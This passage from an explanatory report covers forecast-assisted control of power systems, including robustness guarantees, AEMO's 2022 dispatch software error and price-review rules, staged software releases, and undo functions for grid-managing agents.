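λ² × E + (1 − λ)² × N,

where E grows with the forecast error and N reflects the loss from ignoring the forecast. Suppose N is 1. If E is 0.25, the best λ is 0.8 and the bound is 0.2. If E is 4, the best λ is 0.2 and the bound is 0.8. Partial trust gives a better bound in both cases than full trust (0.25 or 4) or no trust (1).

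The operator doesn't know the forecast error in advance, so the software chooses the λ that would have worked best so far. The method's guarantee assumes a known linear model of the system and is useful only if disturbances and forecasts change gradually. Li and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of car chargers with batteries, using real charging demand from 1 November 2018 and artificial forecast errors. It did nearly as well as the best fixed λ chosen afterwards. The result is encouraging, but the test covers one day, and its model penalises deviations from a battery's target charge instead of enforcing a hard limit.

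In this setting, a controller can even achieve perfect consistency and almost the best possible robustness by following the forecast until it detects a tiny error, then ignoring the forecast for good. This works because the effect of an early mistake fades over time, whereas the water company can't undo its purchase. But real forecasts nearly always contain small errors, so the controller would soon lose all the benefit. Consistency and robustness measure performance only under perfect forecasts and the worst ones, and most forecasts are somewhere in between.

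*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear systems with limits on their state and actions. The controller mixes the forecast with a safe default and adjusts the mix once it can compare earlier forecasts with the true values. In a simulation of a robot following a path, large errors corrupted the forecasts in two of every five steps during the middle third of the run. The forecast's weight in the mix fell almost to zero and the robot stayed stable, while a controller that always relied fully on the forecast became unstable.

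This method relies on accurate measurements of what happened. If a sensor is stuck, the controller may learn to trust a bad forecast or distrust a good one. Li also gives a matching lower bound for linear systems, up to constant factors. The theorem is stated for any controller, but the proof covers only controllers that scale the forecast by a fixed λ.

### A power plant and a grid battery

Christianson, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust machine-learned algorithms for efficient grid operation*, applied the theory to a simulated plant with three gas turbines and a steam turbine. A neural network used forecasts to plan output in 15-minute steps. The baseline was a simple rule that chose the cheapest output for the current step, regardless of later steps. Their program, RobustML, starts with the network's plan and tracks what the network and the rule would each have cost. It switches to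 the rule if the network has become expensive by comparison, and can switch back later.

Two settings, ε and δ, control when it switches. RobustML's total cost is at most

(1 + ε + δ) × the network's cost,

and also at most

(1 + (1 + ε)/δ) × the simple rule's cost + (1 + 2/ε) × D,

where D is the largest possible cost of moving from one plan to the other. With both settings at 1, the cost is at most three times the network's, and at most three times the simple rule's plus 3D. *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice* (2022) had shown that a program that only switches between plans can't guarantee less than three times the cost of the advice and still have a bounded worst case. RobustML can go below three because it assumes that D is finite and allows for it separately.

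With good forecasts, the network's plans cost less than the simple rule's, and RobustML cut costs by 10% to 15%. As Christianson and colleagues added noise to the forecasts, the network's plans became more expensive than the simple rule's. RobustML then roughly matched or beat the simple rule when both its settings were 0.7 or 1. With both at 0.1, it followed the network for too long, because it switches to the simple rule only when that rule would have cost less than a tenth as much. With both at 1, it also cost less than either plan at every level of wind power tested, up to about 400 MW.

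These savings are much smaller than the differences the theorem allows. A guarantee of at most three times the cost rules out a financial disaster, but only the simulation supports the claim that the program will save 10%.

*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen, 2026) studies a grid battery that earns money by trading electricity but wears out with use. Suppose a day's trading would earn €900 and use up 0.01 percentage points of the battery's capacity. If each point could earn €50,000 later, the wear costs €500 and the trade is worthwhile. At €100,000 per point, the wear costs €1,000 and it is better to wait. The right choice depends on electricity prices years ahead, which nobody can forecast reliably.

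The method accepts an outside estimate of this future value. It guarantees total earnings within a factor of 1 + ε of what the owner would earn by following the estimate and, subject to that guarantee, gives the best possible protection against a bad estimate. The analysis assumes known bounds on daily revenue and wear. It also treats each day separately, which is easiest to justify if the battery ends every day at about the same charge.

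This consistency guarantee compares the result with the advice, not with the best possible plan. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026), which studies energy purchases with an extra charge for peak use, defines consistency in the same way. If the advice costs five times as much as the best plan, a rule can stay within 10% of the advice's cost and still cost 5.5 times as much as the best plan, so only the separate robustness bound protects the buyer from bad advice.

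### A limit on cost is not a limit on temperature

A guarantee on total cost doesn't prevent an overheated data hall or an overloaded line. Suppose the best cooling plan costs 100, and the operator counts each breach of the temperature limit as a cost of 150. A rule with a robustness of 3 may cost up to three times as much as the best plan, or 300, so it could breach the limit and still meet its guarantee. Raising the penalty doesn't remove this possibility if the proven robustness ratio rises with it.

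RobustML has a similar gap. The neural network always keeps each turbine within its capacity and matches supply to demand, but Christianson and colleagues acknowledge that the program doesn't enforce strict limits on how fast turbines can change output. Switching between plans could therefore require a faster change in output than a real turbine can make.

Li proves that the controller stays within physical limits, but only under the strong assumption that any action that is safe under one possible forecast is safe under all of them. This assumption excludes the errors that would make a forecast physically dangerous. It fails in the earlier data hall example, where reducing the cooling was safe only if the computing work really stopped.

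*Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that when a data centre reduces its cooling to help the grid, a minor forecast error can immediately break its service commitments. Robust optimisation, which plans for every error within a chosen range, can prevent this but gives no guarantee for errors outside that range. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) instead uses a proven rule-based cooling policy as a reference and requires the learning controller to respect its constraints at every moment. Like the Simplex design, this works only if the trusted policy is safe in current conditions.

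### When worst-case protection is too expensive

The λ = 0.5 rule can be a poor choice when the forecast has a good record. Suppose the water company receives long and short forecasts equally often, and the long ones are always right. After a short forecast, the need usually lasts five days but occasionally lasts 100. Compared with full trust, the rule costs 4 more after every long forecast and saves 71 each time a short forecast is followed by a 100-day need. Full trust is therefore cheaper on average if fewer than about one in 18 short forecasts is wrong in this way.

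The company could do better than either by buying at once after a long forecast and on day 10 after a short one. It would then pay 10 whenever a long forecast was right, and 19 instead of 100 when a short one was badly wrong. But this policy would have a robustness of 10, because the company would pay 10 instead of 1 if a long forecast preceded a one-day need. That mistake wastes 9. Under the λ = 0.5 rule, which has a robustness of 2.9, the company can waste 19 by paying 29 instead of 10. An operator who cares about money lost should therefore check the amounts as well as the ratios.

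## Rolling back an action after the error is found

A water company that buys a generator because of a bad forecast can't undo the purchase by correcting the forecast, and a power plant can't take back electricity it has already produced. Other mistakes are easier to reverse. Reinstalling old software may take less than an hour, although correcting payments may take months. An operator can tolerate more of these mistakes if rollback is fast and complete.

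### A faulty update and its reversal

A change to AEMO's dispatch software on 10 August 2022 inflated reserve requirements across Australia's eastern market and led to corrections to both the software and payments. The table combines times from AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report* (2022) and the Dispute Resolution Panel's *Application for compensation in relation to the scheduling error* (2023). Amounts below are in Australian dollars.

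| Step | When | Time since installation |
|---|---|---|
| AEMO installs the new version | 10 August, 11:30 | – |
| Staff connect the trouble with the update | About 12:10 | 40 minutes |
| The old version is running again | 12:35 | 65 minutes |
| AEMO first informs the market | 13:11 | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| AEMO finishes recalculating prices | By the end of 11 August | About a day and a half |
| The panel awards compensation | 16 May 2023 | Nine months |

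Finding the cause took longer than removing it. AEMO had classed the update as "non-functional" because it was meant to prevent very long calculation times without changing any results. Control room staff therefore didn't know about it and had no reason to suspect the software when reserve requirements jumped. AEMO later recommended notifying more people of such changes and having key staff on standby to confirm that the system works.

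The 65 minutes covered 13 dispatch intervals. The error directly held back about 1,000 MW of wind and solar power. Many owners also reduced their output in response to the extreme reserve prices, and hydro and gas plants replaced most of the missing electricity. Reinstalling the old software stopped this but did not recover the water and gas those plants had already used.

AEMO estimated that the extra reserve and energy would have cost about $200 million at the faulty prices. It recalculated all 13 intervals with the old software and the original inputs. In Tasmania, the price for the interval ending 11:40 fell from $15,500 per megawatt-hour to $487.

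An automatic correction had already failed. When dispatch can't satisfy all its limits, a standard procedure relaxes the violated limits and recalculates the prices. On 10 August this procedure ran on the same faulty software. It marked seven of the 13 intervals as resolved, but some of their prices were still far too high. South Australia's price for the interval ending 11:50 remained at $5,140, but the old software later calculated it as $468. The market rules did not provide for revising prices that the procedure had resolved, but AEMO revised them anyway.

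The Dispute Resolution Panel awarded $228,287 to ten companies for electricity they would have been told to produce if the software had worked. One Queensland generator withdrew its claim after the panel questioned it. Prices there had been negative in eight of the 13 intervals, so the generator had gained overall by producing less.

The award is a poor measure of the total harm. Only generators in the dispatch system and owners of certain power links can claim, and the recalculation did not reverse the changes owners had made to their offers. The panel and the dispute adviser also cost about $23,700, roughly a tenth of the sum awarded.

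### Australia's rule for manifestly incorrect inputs

AEMO has a faster way to correct prices when dispatch has used bad data. Its *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023) describes software that flags a five-minute interval for review if a region's price and the power flow into or out of that region have both changed by more than set amounts since the previous interval.

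The price test has two parameters, X and Y. In the 2023 version, X was $20 and Y was 3, except in Tasmania, where Y was 4. The test ignores minus signs. If the smaller of the two prices is above X, the change divided by that price must exceed Y to raise an alarm. Otherwise, the change itself must exceed X × Y, which was $60 outside Tasmania. This second rule prevents alarms over small changes near zero, such as a rise from $1 to $5.

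The flow test depends on the power link and sometimes on the direction. On the Heywood link between Victoria and South Australia, the planned flow must change by more than 300 MW. These examples apply both tests to South Australia:

| Previous price | New price | Price test | Change in Heywood flow | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $210 | 160 / 50 = 3.2, passes | 350 MW | Yes |
| $50 | $210 | 160 / 50 = 3.2, passes | 250 MW | No |
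| $50 | $190 | 140 / 50 = 2.8, fails | 350 MW | No |
| $10 | $75 | Change of $65, passes | 350 MW | Yes |
| $10 | $65 | Change of $55, fails | 350 MW | No |

If a region is cut off from the rest of the grid and has no flow in either interval, a price jump alone is enough.

A flag automatically triggers a notice that the price is not final. Staff then have 30 minutes to decide whether an input was manifestly wrong. If they reject the price, the price from the last interval not under review replaces it. If they do nothing, the original price stands. Later intervals are also under review until staff decide or the 30 minutes run out.

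Correcting a false electricity price spares customers from paying it, but it can't recover the fuel a plant has already burned. Suppose a false reading raises the price from $50 to $210 per megawatt-hour, and dispatch calls on a gas plant that costs $200 per megawatt-hour to run. The plant produces 60 MW for five minutes, or 5 megawatt-hours, and uses $1,000 of fuel. At $210, it would receive $1,050. If staff correct the price to $50, it receives $250 and loses $750, unless it can claim compensation.

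The replacement price is also only an estimate. If demand was rising at the time, the correct price might have been $70 instead of $50. Recalculating with correct inputs would be more accurate, but it can take much longer than half an hour, as it did in August 2022.

### What the flags caught

AEMO has to review how well the rule works, and its figures for 2020 and 2021 show that flags rarely identified a real error.

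| Year | Intervals flagged | Intervals with a real error | Errors that staff rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 376 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 616 | 5 | 2 |

Over the two years, about one flag in 200 was right. Most of the false alarms in 2020 came from two links, according to AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Dispatch Intervals Subject to Review* (2021). Heywood accounted for 46%, mainly because wind and solar farms had switched their offers between negative and positive prices. Terranora, a smaller link between New South Wales and Queensland, accounted for 34%. Most of Terranora's false alarms occurred because wasting power reduces the calculated cost when prices are negative, so the optimiser selected routes with higher losses and the flow on the link swung back and forth.

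Changes in offers can set off several alarms in a row. On 5 February 2021, South Australia's price went from −$984 to $7, then to −$1,000 and then to $43 in successive intervals. The software flagged all three changes, although every input was correct.

Staff missed three of the five real errors in 2021, according to AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Trading Intervals Subject to Review* (2022). On 24 January, lost measurements distorted dispatch, and Queensland's price rose from $427 to $2,173 in one interval and to $15,000 in the next. The software flagged two of the affected intervals, but staff accepted the prices. Three days later they accepted a price of $1,279 in Tasmania, up from $34, after someone had accidentally disabled a protection scheme on the cable to Victoria.

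The long run of false alarms may have contributed to staff missing three errors, because they had accepted hundreds of correct prices and had little reason to expect a wrong one. AEMO also argued that fewer false alarms would make wrong decisions less likely. In July 2022 it raised the flow threshold from 150 to 300 MW at Heywood and from 80 to 100 MW at Terranora. The new thresholds would still have flagged all three errors, because each also involved a large change on a link whose threshold stayed the same.

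Treating silence as acceptance makes sense given this record. If silence had meant rejection, a busy control room would have replaced about 200 correct prices for every wrong one. However, an error stands if nobody recognises it in time.

These reviews cover only the intervals that the software flagged, so they can't show how many errors it missed. The software did not flag the faulty update of August 2022, for example, because that update mainly changed reserve requirements, which the rule did not check at the time. Staff could not start a review themselves either, because they may add an interval only if the software has flagged the one before it.

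### Reserve thresholds and the changes of 2026

After the 2022 error, AEMO added a software test that, from December 2023, flagged any interval in which a region's requirement for one type of reserve exceeded 500 MW. The faulty update had pushed one requirement above 4,500 MW, so the new test would almost certainly have caught it.

The threshold was too low for a grid with lines out of service. Reserve must cover the largest single failure the operator considers credible. When maintenance leaves a region dependent on one link carrying 800 MW, losing that link becomes the largest failure, and the correct requirement can exceed 500 MW for days. The rule generated 6,650 automatic notices from the start of 2026 to 7 April, according to AEMO's *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in the Automated Procedures* (2026). Companies complained, and AEMO raised the threshold to 1,000 MW on 28 April.

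A wider revision followed in September. AEMO (2026) had proposed new flow thresholds for the main links from New South Wales to Queensland and Victoria, a threshold for a new link to South Australia, and new values for X and for the reserve test. It also proposed temporary thresholds for abnormal conditions, which deal more directly with the problem of early 2026. If someone sets and removes them at the right times, they avoid the need for a permanent threshold high enough for a week of maintenance, which would miss smaller errors for the rest of the year.

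X matters most when prices are close to zero, which is now common on sunny days. With X at $20, a price that starts at $10 has to change by more than $60 to trigger an alarm. If X were $40, it would have to change by more than $120. The higher threshold would prevent many false alarms, but it could also miss a faulty forecast at midday, when a large error in megawatts may change the price only a little.

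AEMO's public declaration doesn't show whether the rule flagged the false solar forecasts of 19 August 2025. The reserve test probably didn't flag them, because the requirement for reserve against high frequency reached only 400 MW. The price and flow test is harder to judge because farms in every mainland region had false forecasts, so prices could have risen in several regions without a large change in the flow between them. A flag would not have lowered the frequency, because the review changes only prices.

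AEMO declared the incident a scheduling error on 27 November 2025, more than three months later. McArdle suggested that plants that had reduced output to correct the frequency might be able to claim compensation for lost sales. Their claims could be difficult because the compensation in the 2022 case went to plants that had been instructed to produce too little, whereas many of the plants that corrected the frequency in 2025 did so by producing less than instructed.

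### Recalculating a spoiled forecast

AEMO also runs Western Australia's separate electricity market. On 5 February 2025, live data from several plants there dropped out and distorted a forecast used in dispatch. AEMO's *Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2025) describes the two methods staff used to correct the error.

For the intervals at 10:10, 10:15 and 10:20, AEMO used the results of the last good run, from 10:05. For 10:25, 10:30 and 10:35, it corrected the faulty inputs and reran the dispatch program. The 10:25 correction did not materially change prices, so AEMO listed only the other five intervals as affected.

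An old result is available immediately and needs no repaired data, but it becomes less accurate with each interval. By 10:35 the 10:05 run would have been half an hour out of date, long enough for conditions to change significantly on a sunny morning. Recalculation accounts for changes since then, but only if someone can establish what the inputs should have been.

Rolling back an action isn't always possible. In April 2025, readings from a battery in Western Australia froze at one value and corrupted the demand forecast. AEMO (2025) reported that no alternative forecast was available for the affected intervals, so there was nothing to recalculate from. A second forecast from a simpler model, stored every five minutes, might have provided a substitute. It would have needed to use different measurements, or the frozen battery reading would have corrupted it too.

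### Actions that nobody can undo

Reconnecting customers only partly reverses load shedding. In South Australia in 2017, some customers waited about an hour for the network company to reconnect them. Reconnection also doesn't replace the electricity they went without. A household can run its washing machine later, but a factory may have to throw away a spoiled batch.

Reconnecting an area can also briefly push its demand above the level before the cut. Refrigerators and air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times, but after an hour without power, most of them start together. An area that used 100 MW before the cut might briefly need 150 MW, so an operator with only 120 MW to spare would have to reconnect it in stages. This matters less if a false forecast caused the cut, because the grid then probably has enough power, but the operator has to confirm that first.

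Water that has passed through a hydroelectric turbine also can't be recovered unless the plant can pump it back. Suppose a false forecast of high demand leads a plant to release enough water to generate 100 megawatt-hours. If pumping and generating together return 80% of the electricity used, putting the water back takes 125 megawatt-hours. An ordinary dam has no pumps, so its operator must wait for rain to refill the reservoir. If the forecast was too low and the plant kept its water, the operator can still release it later, though perhaps after the shortage has passed.

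Shutting down a power plant that was started by mistake can do more damage than leaving it running. Suppose an operator starts a gas plant at 06:00 because of a false forecast. The plant must run for at least eight hours and then stay off for at least six. By 14:00 the operator knows that the start was unnecessary and could switch the plant off, but it then couldn't restart before 20:00 and would miss the evening peak at 18:00. Keeping it running for those four hours may be cheaper. The operator can no longer restore the morning's state, so they have to decide based on the current state of the grid.

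Before an automated system goes into service, its operator can sort its actions by how much harm would remain after reversing them. A battery that starts charging by mistake can stop within seconds, losing only a little energy, so software can reasonably start charging on weak evidence. Cutting power to customers requires much stronger evidence, because restoring it later leaves most of the harm in place.

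### Releasing an update in stages

The 2022 update had passed several tests. Since March it had been in pre-production, a simulated copy of the live system, and an outside company had certified the software. AEMO found that these checks could not have been expected to catch the defect, because the tests mainly covered calculation time.

Some limits in the dispatch program combine several formulas. The new version calculated only the first and used a default value for each of the others. In one reserve requirement, a term that is normally close to zero received its default of 1,100 MW, and the program multiplied it by four. This added 4,400 MW to the requirement. The certifier's test cases included no limit with more than one formula.

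Running both versions on the same live inputs would probably have exposed the fault, because one would have calculated a requirement thousands of megawatts higher than the other. If an update is not supposed to change results, any difference beyond rounding is a warning. An update meant to improve forecasts is harder to test this way, because its results should differ and someone has to judge which version is right.

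Forecasting companies can use a *staged release*, updating a few solar farms before the rest, as suggested earlier. A market operator can't update its dispatch program plant by plant, because each plant's target depends on the targets for all the others. It can instead introduce a new version one use at a time. AEMO's program produces both the live dispatch and the look-ahead schedules, so a new version could calculate only the schedules at first. A fault during that stage would give companies misleading forecasts, but no plant would receive a false target.

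Longer stages are more likely to reveal rare faults. If a fault appears only in conditions that occur on one day in 20, independently of the day before, a two-week stage has a 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, chance of missing it. A 60-day stage has about a 5% chance of missing it. However, a stage run in spring can't test how a demand model behaves in a winter storm.

Staging also keeps a working version available. In 2022, AEMO needed only about 25 minutes to restore the old program once it knew the cause. An update that also changes the format of stored data could take much longer to reverse, because the old program might not be able to read the new one's data. Operators can check for this by practising the reversal before the release.

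### Undo functions for AI agents

An AI agent, meaning software that chooses and carries out a series of actions, may change many settings before anyone notices a mistake. Reinstalling an earlier version of the agent doesn't reverse those changes, so each action needs an undo function that records the earlier state and can restore it.

The order in which software undoes the steps of an action matters. Suppose a town gets its power through line 1 while line 2 is off. An agent switches line 2 on and then line 1 off. To undo this safely, the software must reverse the order and switch line 1 on before it switches line 2 off. If it undid the steps in their original order, it would switch line 2 off first and black out the town.

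Conditions may also have changed since the agent acted. Suppose a battery must keep at least 40% of its charge for emergencies. At 14:00, an agent lowers that minimum to 10% because of a false forecast of low demand, and by 17:00 power sales have drained the battery to 12%. Undoing the change restores the 40% setting but not the charge. The battery's controller may then start charging at full power just as the evening peak begins, adding to the peak. A better undo function would restore the setting gradually or wait until power is plentiful.

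A rollback test should check the equipment's state as well as its settings after the undo, and should include a delay during which other events occur. The experiments with Microsoft's server software described earlier tested a repair in which the program returned borrowed processor cores. Cores are an easy case because a returned core works as well as it did before, whereas undoing an action doesn't restore the water or battery charge it used.

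An undo function also needs a trigger. As with the backup controllers described earlier, the trigger should use a separate measurement, such as grid frequency, rather than the forecast that caused the mistake. The automatic price correction of August 2022 lacked this independence because it checked faulty results with the same software that had produced them.
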